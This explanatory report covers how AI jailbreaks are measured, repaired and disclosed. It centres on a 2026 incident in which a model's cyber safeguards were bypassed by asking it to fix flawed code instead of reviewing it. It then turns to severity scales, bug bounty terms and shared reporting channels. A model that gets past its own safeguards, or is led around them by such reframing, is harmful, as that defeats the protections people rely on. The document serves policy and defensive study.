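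Testers should report the attackers' experience, access and number along with the hours worked. The number matters because a hundred equally skilled people working separately would get through 580 hours of work in less than six hours. Testers should also repeat the measurement after each change to the model or its filters, and whenever someone publishes a new attack technique.

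## The jailbreak report that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, a report of a single jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide three days after releasing it. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and for at least part of the dispute, Anthropic couldn't be certain it had the same evidence as the government.

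### From release to suspension

On Tuesday, 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to approved partners doing defensive security work. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

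Testers had already found some ways past Fable 5's safeguards. According to CNAS, which cites the model's technical document, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-message conversations within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic still maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for cyber tasks.

By Thursday, 11 June, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found another bypass. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read their report because Anthropic asked for her opinion. She explains in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked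 it to fix the code instead. The researchers used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches.

Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Three days before their article appeared, Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic or why Amazon had tested the safeguards.

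Accounts also differ on how the government found out. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else, and that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. If so, officials were already looking for weaknesses in Fable 5 when they learned of this one.

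Amazon shared its report with officials on Thursday night, and at least five other companies called them between then and Friday morning, according to Axios. Axios doesn't say what those companies had found. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the evidence. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the NSA concluded it was possible to remove Fable 5's guardrails.

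Anthropic and the White House give very different accounts of Friday, 12 June. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but gave no further details. A senior White House official told Politico that the restrictions were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Politico reported three calls in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information. He did not commit to withdrawing the model.

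The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., more than four hours after the 1 p.m. call and nearly three hours after the 90-minute deadline, so the ultimatum and the hours of discussion could both have happened. The directive used export control powers to require government approval before Anthropic gave any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for all users.

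### Who had the prompts

The Amazon report evidently included the prompts, because Moussouris gives their wording. The table shows what each party is known to have had.

| Date | Amazon | US government | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | No bypass reported yet | Nothing on this bypass | Nothing on this bypass |
| 11 June | The prompts and a written report | Jassy's description by phone, then the report that night | A notice from Amazon, of uncertain date and content |
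| 12 June | The prompts and the report | The report and the NSA's review of it | A verbal description from the government, and a report that it believed to be the same one |
| 13 to 30 June | The report, which it reviewed with Anthropic | The report and its own tests | The report and the supporting evidence |
| 1 July | The report | The report and test results for the new safeguards | The report and a classifier trained to block the technique |

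Anthropic's complaint about "verbal evidence" concerned what the government had given it. In the same statement, the company said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a written report. Anthropic may have had the report before the directive arrived. Moussouris writes that nobody expected an export control when the company asked for her view, and Kahn reports that an unnamed source suggested to Axios that consulting her had helped provoke one.

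The missing confirmation still mattered because the NSA's reported conclusion was much broader than anything Moussouris describes. If the agency had developed a stronger version of the bypass, Anthropic could have studied Amazon's report closely and still misjudged what worried officials. A developer in that position can fix the example it has but can't know whether that is the fix the government wants.

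About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, but most outsiders knew the jailbreak report only from descriptions. Moussouris writes that her colleagues had not read it and that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had. The letter is therefore good evidence of how useful these models are to people who defend computer systems, but weaker evidence about this particular bypass.

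### What the bypass proved

Officials regarded the bypass as a real failure of the safeguards, and CNAS quotes the administration as calling its source a "highly credible trusted partner". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had dismissed the risk and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that the restrictions would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

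In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that Friday, Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later tested this claim and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

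These are Anthropic's own tests, but they have some outside support. Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter and had spoken with technical staff involved, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

The tests are strong evidence that what Amazon obtained was harmless, but weaker evidence about what someone else could have obtained with the same technique. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were publicly known or that they had planted themselves, so the answers were already available. To learn whether the technique was dangerous, a tester would need to try it on code with unknown flaws that weaker models miss. Kahn points out that a model must find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to search for weaknesses.

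This may be why the comparison with weaker models didn't persuade officials. One of them told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, the same bypass is worse on Fable 5 than on GPT-5.5, because Fable 5's filters restrict a more capable model. After two weeks of joint review with the government and Amazon, Anthropic answered that the technique had not exposed any capability unique to Mythos.

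The jailbreak probably wasn't the government's only reason for the restrictions. Semafor's source said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic responded that the White House had never raised this with the company, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5's release, and that a dispute over which organisations could use Mythos had damaged trust. A smaller flaw may trigger restrictions if the government already distrusts the developer.

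In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi concluded that there had been no jailbreak, but that Anthropic should still have taken the model down. A short voluntary pause would have given both sides time to compare evidence. Anthropic objected that withdrawing a widely used model over one narrow bypass would set a standard no developer could meet, since every safeguard in the industry has similar gaps.

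### The safety margin

Anthropic classified the bypass as minor because of how it had set its filters. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited use** includes ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems.
- **High-risk dual use** includes breaking into systems as a test and developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Professionals do this work legitimately, but so do criminals illegally.
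- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- **Benign use** includes debugging, installing patches and fixing simple or known flaws.

Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two groups. Their safety margin also includes a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones, and Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

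The bookshop from the earlier examples could similarly have its filter block every question about the last chapter, including how many pages it has, to make sure the assistant never names the murderer. A customer who tricks the assistant into giving the page count has got past the filter but learned nothing secret. In Anthropic's terms, this is a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak would reveal the ending of one novel, and a universal one would work for every novel in the shop.

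Anthropic places all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June in the minor category. That category fits the requests to fix known flaws, but the exploit code is harder to classify. In the detailed list of categories it published after the relaunch, Anthropic puts exploit development under high-risk dual use and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that standard, one of Fable 5's answers seems to have gone beyond the margin, even if every other model could have produced it.

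The boundary also depends on information the filter doesn't have. Finding a flaw is low-risk if other widely available models could find it and high-risk if only Fable 5 could. The classifier has to assess each request during the conversation, without running the other models for comparison. A wide margin is a reasonable response to this uncertainty, but it burdens programmers whose requests resemble the dangerous ones.

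### The repair

Senior technical staff from Anthropic had arrived in Washington by Sunday, 14 June, but talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Axios's *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said the company wanted to show it had already resolved the problem. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA found Anthropic's changes inadequate, and the company made further fixes. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

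The main fix was a new classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. This resembles rapid response, although Anthropic hasn't published how many examples it used or whether it generated variants. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the small remainder, it says, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The figure is narrower than it sounds:

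- It covers the specific technique in Amazon's report. It doesn't measure how well the classifier stops rewordings of the request or a different route to the same result. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, repaired filters let through many more attacks once the attackers altered their method.
- It is a rate per case, and Anthropic doesn't report how many cases it tested. At a 1% failure rate, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 69 independent attempts.
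- It doesn't include false positives. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase.

The missing false positive rate could matter a lot because requests to fix code are common. If one in 10,000 of them came from an attacker, and the new classifier wrongly blocked an extra 1% of the rest, it would block about 100 honest programmers for every attacker it stopped.

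The fallback to Opus 4.8 also limits what the repair can achieve. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration, so an attacker who repeated Amazon's experiment might get much the same result from the weaker model. The repair is useful mainly if the technique could have made Fable 5 produce something more dangerous, which Amazon's experiment did not settle.

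Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would only make the model worse for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, the company could block the behaviour, but the extra false positives support her second prediction. In July, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The US official said that CAISI had rejected the first changes. Both accounts can be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have one known gap. But both are second-hand, and one comes from the company whose product was under review.

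The controls lasted 18 days, whereas Sangfor, the Chinese security company described earlier, reports updating its filter for a new technique within a day. Anthropic hasn't said how long the retraining took, but according to Axios, officials held scores of meetings involving many agencies. Much of the delay probably came from deciding what would count as a repair, and a faster training method would have done little to shorten that.

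Anthropic has since begun to relax its cyber restrictions for some users after checking who they are. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three levels of access for approved security workers. Anthropic tested the levels by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated cyber operations five times each. Without verified access, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the basic level for defenders, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With the level for authorised attack testing, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

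Verification helps with the problem that caused the dispute, which is that the same request to find a flaw can come from the code's owner or from a thief. But it also makes approved accounts valuable to attackers, because someone who stole an account approved for attack testing would not need a jailbreak for most of this work.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

During the dispute, neither side could appeal to an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

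- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The highest score is 4, for output at the level of an expert or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
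- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The assessor adds the scores and converts the total into one of five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each band is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. With c, b, w and d for the four scores, g for the conversion and L for the final band, the rule is

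$$L\ge g(c+b+w+d)\ \text{ if } c>0,\qquad L=0\ \text{ if } c=0$$

The inequality means an assessor may raise the calculated band but never lower it. An assessor might raise it, for example, because a single output is dangerous by itself, such as one that reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or because the weakness will take a long time to repair. The rule against lowering it presumably prevents a developer from arguing that its own failures are less severe.

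Adding the axis scores can rank a less serious jailbreak above a more serious one. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, a well-known jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly could total 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret jailbreak that gives expert help with almost anything would total 4 + 4 + 4 + 0 = 12. An assessor could correct this by raising the secret jailbreak's band, but could not lower the well-known jailbreak's band.

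The scale measures capability gain against the tools that exist at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. In two versions of the example, set in December 2021, no other tool can find the flaw, so the jailbreak is severe. In the third, the model does the same thing today, when every scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain and the overall band are both zero.

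On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would also rate CJS-0, because every other model tested could produce the same results. Anthropic therefore helped write a scale that would give a zero to the incident that took its own product offline. That doesn't make the scale wrong, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds little risk. But officials who worried about what else the technique could extract would have disputed the score for capability gain, so a shared scale would only have shifted the argument to that score.

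The baseline has also risen since June. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) assess an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete exploits by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but if they are right, attackers can now use GLM-5.3 for some of what once required jailbreaking Mythos. A jailbreak of Fable 5 could then score lower than it would have in June, even if Anthropic had improved nothing. Scoring jailbreaks against this baseline is sensible for deciding which repair is most urgent, but it is a poor way to judge whether a developer's safeguards are working.

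### What confidentiality does to the score

A technique scores 0 on discoverability if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. It gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. Confidentiality lowers the score because fewer criminals learn of a privately reported technique while the developer works on a fix.

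It also gives a developer a way to lower a flaw's severity score without fixing the flaw. Suppose a jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 3 for ease of weaponization. If the person who found it stays silent, the total is 8. If they publish it, the total rises by the full discoverability score, although the model is as vulnerable as before. Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how quickly it responds, so a confidential report could get a slower repair than a public one. A researcher who felt ignored would then have a reason to publish the jailbreak or threaten to.

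Someone else could also find the same technique even if the first person to find it keeps it secret. Amazon's bypass used an ordinary request that any programmer might type. A trusted reporter disclosed it privately, which suggests a score of 0, but it was simple enough to treat as public and give the full score. A safer rule would give no credit for confidentiality when a technique is easy to rediscover, and would otherwise give credit only for a fixed repair period.

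### The CNAS proposal and the November framework

CNAS had proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. They overlap with Anthropic's but aren't the same.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the attacker gains? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does the jailbreak work on? | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within one field or across several |
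| Does it still work in long conversations and agent tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
| Who can obtain the technique? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that works for one answer may fail over the hundreds of steps in a real cyberattack. In Amazon's case, people had to do several of the steps by hand. CNAS's diffusion axis also distinguishes a technique published in outline from a prompt that anyone can copy. The outline of Amazon's method was public within days, and for a request this simple, the outline may be almost as useful as the prompt.

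CNAS doesn't add the axes into a score. It recommends that CAISI and the NSA receive jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry before the government decides on a response. Responses could range from patching one jailbreak to closing public access. The main factual question in June was whether Amazon's technique could get more from Fable 5 than from weaker models, and this process would have addressed it. Testers would have needed the actual prompts, because they can't run a verbal description on a model.

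Anthropic called its scale an early draft and asked for criticism. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released the first version of a common framework. According to Kumari, the framework is meant to measure the severity of attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards and help developers decide which weaknesses need attention. Ferreira compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws, and reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Because capability gain is still part of the assessment, assessors still need to compare each jailbroken model with whatever else attackers can use at the time.

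## Bug bounties, confidentiality agreements and open reporting

Amazon's researchers could take their jailbreak of Fable 5 to people they knew at Anthropic, and their chief executive could mention it to the White House. Most people who find a jailbreak have no such contacts and depend on whatever reporting channel the developer offers. The channel's terms determine what they may publish and whether other developers see the attack.

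### The biology bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic each run one for universal jailbreaks that extract help with biological weapons. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty on GPT-5.5 into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Since 28 July it has covered only GPT-5.6, though OpenAI plans to add later models. Applicants state their affiliation and experience, and those accepted must sign a confidentiality agreement.

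The earlier terms, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), required a single prompt to get answers to five biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The confidentiality agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI promised the full reward only to the first person to succeed, so a second person with a quite different jailbreak had no claim to it, even though OpenAI could have learned as much from the second jailbreak.

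Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, more than double what the company offered in the first trial of its filters. Accepted participants get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with its current filters. Anthropic grades their reports with an internal rubric and decides alone which ones qualify.

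Participants may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need Anthropic's permission to disclose any jailbreak, including those it has already fixed. Anthropic may use, share and publish their submissions indefinitely for safety research and model development. It could therefore give a competitor an attack example that the person who found it could not share without permission.

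OpenAI pays more for the worst flaws in its ordinary software than for a universal biology jailbreak. In November 2026, it raised the maximum reward for an exceptional critical flaw to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). But the usual base reward for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT is at most $30,000, so most serious software flaws earn less than the jailbreak.

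### Channels open to anyone

Anthropic launched a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks when Fable 5 returned in July 2026. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock.

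Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two Anthropic programmes to outside pressure, since the government had just forced Fable 5 offline over a cyber jailbreak. The timing supports their explanation, but Anthropic also had a safety reason to be stricter about biology, where a leaked jailbreak could contribute to mass deaths. The company had classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor.

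They also write that a researcher who isn't accepted into a bounty program, or won't sign the agreement, has nowhere safe to report a biology jailbreak. That is too strong in Anthropic's case, because its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), also dated 16 March, links to a form where outsiders can report universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. Anthropic doesn't mention an application on the page, but it also doesn't promise payment, a reply or a fix.

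In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty that excludes jailbreaks and directs researchers to its private campaigns for those. The bounty accepts prompt injections that take over a user's agent, if they work at least half the time. OpenAI's most open channel is thus for the kind of attack that GPT-Red already generates in large numbers. OpenAI might learn more from outside reports of jailbreaks, since the UK's AI Security Institute kept finding universal jailbreaks that the company's own search had missed.

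### Companies that exclude jailbreaks

As of August 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they had, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI asks people to email its safety team instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. SpaceXAI may have fixed the flaw without telling him, but researchers can't know that if the company doesn't respond.

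Google directs users to the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and a form for reporting unlawful content. Both are for complaints about a particular answer, and neither has a place to describe the method that produced it. Without that description, Google would have to work out which part of the conversation defeated its safeguards.

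Google's reason is that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". OpenAI made a similar argument in 2023. TechTarget reported that it excluded model safety issues from its bounty because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI still asked people to report these issues through a separate form, so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

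No single report can make a model immune to jailbreaks, so the argument is right about jailbreaks in general, but a developer can often fix the particular one reported. Anthropic trained a filter against Amazon's technique within weeks, and Peng and colleagues blocked most variants of an attack after seeing one example. Long-term work on safeguards also needs examples to test against. Google has a good reason not to promise a quick fix for every report, but this doesn't justify having no proper channel for them.

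Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* has a more precise rule for deciding which flaws to report like software bugs. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if nearly everyone agrees it is undesirable, criminals could soon use it to do concrete harm, and a specific repair is feasible. Universal jailbreaks and the most serious weaknesses involving biology or hacking qualify. Transluce reports these privately to the developer first. It classifies most other problems with a model's behaviour as behavioural flaws.

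Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also discourages developers from answering. A record that a company knew about a dangerous jailbreak could later help victims prove negligence. As evidence that developers worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by AI, though OpenAI later softened its position. This establishes a motive, but SpaceXAI could just as easily have failed to answer because its safety team was understaffed.

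### Legal protection for researchers

Testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's usage policy, so companies that invite security research often offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) offers safe harbour for compliant research, but it is unclear whether this protects people who report jailbreaks. The policy excludes adversarial testing of models from its scope, yet Anthropic uses the same document to invite people to email jailbreaks in enough detail for it to reproduce them. The rules for Anthropic's general security bounty, dated 7 May 2026, are unclear on the same point.

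OpenAI made a clearer promise in 2024, when it explicitly extended safe harbour to research on model issues if the research followed its policy, although it gave no reward for reporting those issues.

Even a clear safe harbour has limits. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and its promise cannot bind a prosecutor or another company. The promise covers legal action but doesn't mention account bans, which could stop a researcher from checking whether a fix works. Researchers also lose protection if they demand payment before disclosing a flaw. This rule sensibly guards against extortion, but someone outside the paid programmes has to hand over a valuable jailbreak for free to stay protected.

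### The dispute over confidentiality

Suppose a customer discovers that the school quiz trick works on the chat assistants of five bookshops. She reports it to the first shop, which makes her promise never to discuss it with anyone outside the shop. The first shop fixes its assistant, but the other four shops' assistants keep revealing the endings of novels.

This is Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main objection to the biology bounties. They consider it unclear whether a participant who reports a universal jailbreak to one company may warn others, even though these jailbreaks often work on models from several companies. The other companies must then rely on the first to pass on the attack, for example under the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. Governments and the public also can't learn how serious the jailbreaks are or how fast companies fix them.

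Anthropic already accepts a more open approach for ordinary software. In its 2025 disclosure policy, it asks researchers to report a shared flaw separately to every affected company, and in its May 2026 bounty rules, it promises never to restrict such reports. When Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's software, its target for publishing the details is 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or after a patch is released, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, due to take effect in January 2027. Participants in its biology bounty, however, have no date after which they may publish.

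Broad agreements may also put off skilled people. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not get paid. On the forum Hacker News, someone interested in OpenAI's biology bounty wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Others complained that participants who sign have no recourse if OpenAI rejects their report. These comments don't measure how many capable researchers stayed away, but OpenAI may have lost attack examples from any who did.

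Researchers who refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement may publish instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many jailbreakers post their findings on X. When reporting channels fail, they expect some people to publish for attention or in retaliation, and others to force a quick fix. Wanting to force a fix is understandable in someone whose private report got only an automated reply. Some people might sell a jailbreak to criminals, a risk that Anthropic itself has linked to the lack of well-paid legitimate channels, though its own cyber programme is unpaid.

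The developers' best argument is that criminals can copy a published prompt before the company fixes the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that a powerful jailbreak is not safe to post openly. Publication can be dangerous even after a fix, because repaired filters tend to stop the original attack much better than altered versions of it. Publishing details of Anthropic's filters or test questions would also help attackers prepare.

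These are good reasons to keep complete prompts and dangerous answers secret for a long time, but not to withhold them from another developer whose model has the same flaw, since that developer has just as much reason to protect them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that would still forbid publishing harmful answers and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or an agreed delay, and notify governments and other affected developers at any time.

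This would resolve most of the conflict, but not for jailbreaks as simple as Amazon's, where a general description reveals nearly as much as the prompt itself. In those cases, the researcher would need to wait until the fix had held up in testing.

### An illustration with assumed numbers

A rough way to compare these policies is to multiply the number of capable attackers who know a technique by the number of days until its repair. For each affected model m, let k be the number of attackers and T the number of days. The total exposure is

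$$E=\sum_m k_m T_m$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two capable attackers already know a jailbreak when an honest researcher finds it, and that publishing it would raise that number to 50. If the researcher tells nobody, the developer takes 300 days to discover and fix the flaw. After a private report, the developer takes 30 days, or 20 if the researcher has set a publication date, because it wants to finish before then. After immediate publication, the developer takes three days.

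The table gives the exposure in attacker-days. In the last two columns, only one model is affected.

| What the researcher does | One model affected | Five companies' models affected | First repair fails, second takes 10 more days | Nobody else knows the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | 600 | 3,000 | 620 | 0 |
| Reports to one developer under a broad agreement | 60 | 2,460 | 80 | 0 |
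| Reports to every affected developer and publishes after the first repair | 40 | 200 | 540 | 0 |
| Publishes immediately | 150 | 750 | 650 | 144 |

When a jailbreak affects only one model, reporting it privately is much safer than publishing it immediately. Immediate publication is safer if the jailbreak works on five companies' models, because the confidentiality agreement leaves four of them exposed for 300 days each. If the agreement allowed the researcher to warn all five companies, the exposure would fall from 2,460 to 300.

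If the first fix blocks only the attack's original wording, publishing the attack gives 50 attackers a technique they can adapt, so reporting it privately is much safer than publishing on schedule.

Both problems are realistic, because attacks often transfer between models and repaired filters do much worse against altered attacks. If both occur, exposure is 2,560 under the broad agreement, 2,700 if researchers publish after the first repair, and 400 if they privately tell all five developers and publish only after the second repair. On these numbers, researchers should warn every affected developer at once and delay publication until someone has tested the repair against variations of the attack.

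The result also depends on whether the developer responds. With one affected model, a private report is worse than immediate publication if the developer takes more than 75 days to fix the vulnerability. A company that ignores safety reports therefore weakens its case for asking researchers not to publish.

The hardest number to estimate is how many attackers already know the technique. Research by one of the disclosure proposal's two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Criminals could probably find these too, so keeping them secret would protect few people. By contrast, paid attackers never fully broke Anthropic's final filter system, so a jailbreak that did would probably be known to very few people, and publishing it would do more damage.

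The calculation treats every attacker-day as equally harmful, although a biological weapons expert could do more harm in a day than a petty thief could in a year. It also leaves out the drawbacks of a hurried repair. A filter built in three days could well block even more harmless requests than Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5.

### Evidence from software flaws

Economists have studied the same trade-off in ordinary software. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that public disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that likelihood stays constant, disclosure would cut an average wait of 30 days to about 12.

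This supports the assumption that publicity speeds up repairs, but the effect appears smaller than the one used in the table. If repairs took 12 days instead of three, immediate publication would give an exposure of 600 for one model, the same as telling nobody.

In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that flaws that were both public and patched attracted more attacks, on average, than secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. When a company patched a secret flaw, attacks rose sharply and then declined. A likely explanation is that the patch shows attackers where the flaw is before many users have installed it.

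That danger should be smaller for an AI model that runs as an online service, because the developer can update the filter for every user at once. It is larger for open-weight models, because the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

A good software patch removes the faulty code and stops the old attack from working, but retraining a filter only makes an attack less likely to succeed, and attackers can look for a wording it still misses. The software studies are therefore better evidence of how companies respond to publicity than of how safe it is to publish an attack on an AI model after a repair.

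More recent figures suggest that finding more flaws doesn't automatically lead to more attacks. The Next Web reports that Oracle patched 1,449 flaws in its July 2026 update, compared with 309 a year earlier, partly because AI models now find so many. But the security company VulnCheck logged only 495 flaws known to have been exploited in the first half of 2026, and considered the danger from AI-assisted discovery overhyped. These figures don't isolate the effect of publication, but they are a reason not to assume that attackers use every flaw they could learn about.

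### A shared place to report jailbreaks

A shared reporting channel would let a researcher report a jailbreak once and reach every affected developer. Software security has had one since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) opened at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CERT/CC accepts reports, coordinates fixes among the companies involved and then publishes an advisory. Barton-Cooper and Gleave emphasise that no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely under this system.

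*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposed something similar for AI, including standard flaw reports, safe harbour for researchers who act in good faith, and a centre to coordinate disclosure. Myers wrote in *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* that the team planned a prototype website and was discussing a pilot of the centre with partners.

On 1 July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) followed with a working system, FLARE-AI, released in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Anyone can use this open-source tool to report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. Users answer follow-up questions based on their earlier answers, and the tool then produces a standard, machine-readable report, which they can send to several developers and coordinators at once. Before building it, the team examined 12 existing reporting systems and gathered comments from 49 experts at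 32 organisations.

At its release, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. Reports can go to VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate repairs. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that staff there review each report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give a flaw a CVE number, the standard public identifier for software vulnerabilities. That should help companies that build products on someone else's model and might otherwise never hear about the flaw.

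Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to check researchers' identities, grade jailbreaks by a common standard and notify developers and governments at the same time. Participating companies would fund the rewards. The organisation would also publish how often researchers find jailbreaks in each model and how long fixes take. These figures would help researchers decide how long to wait before publishing.

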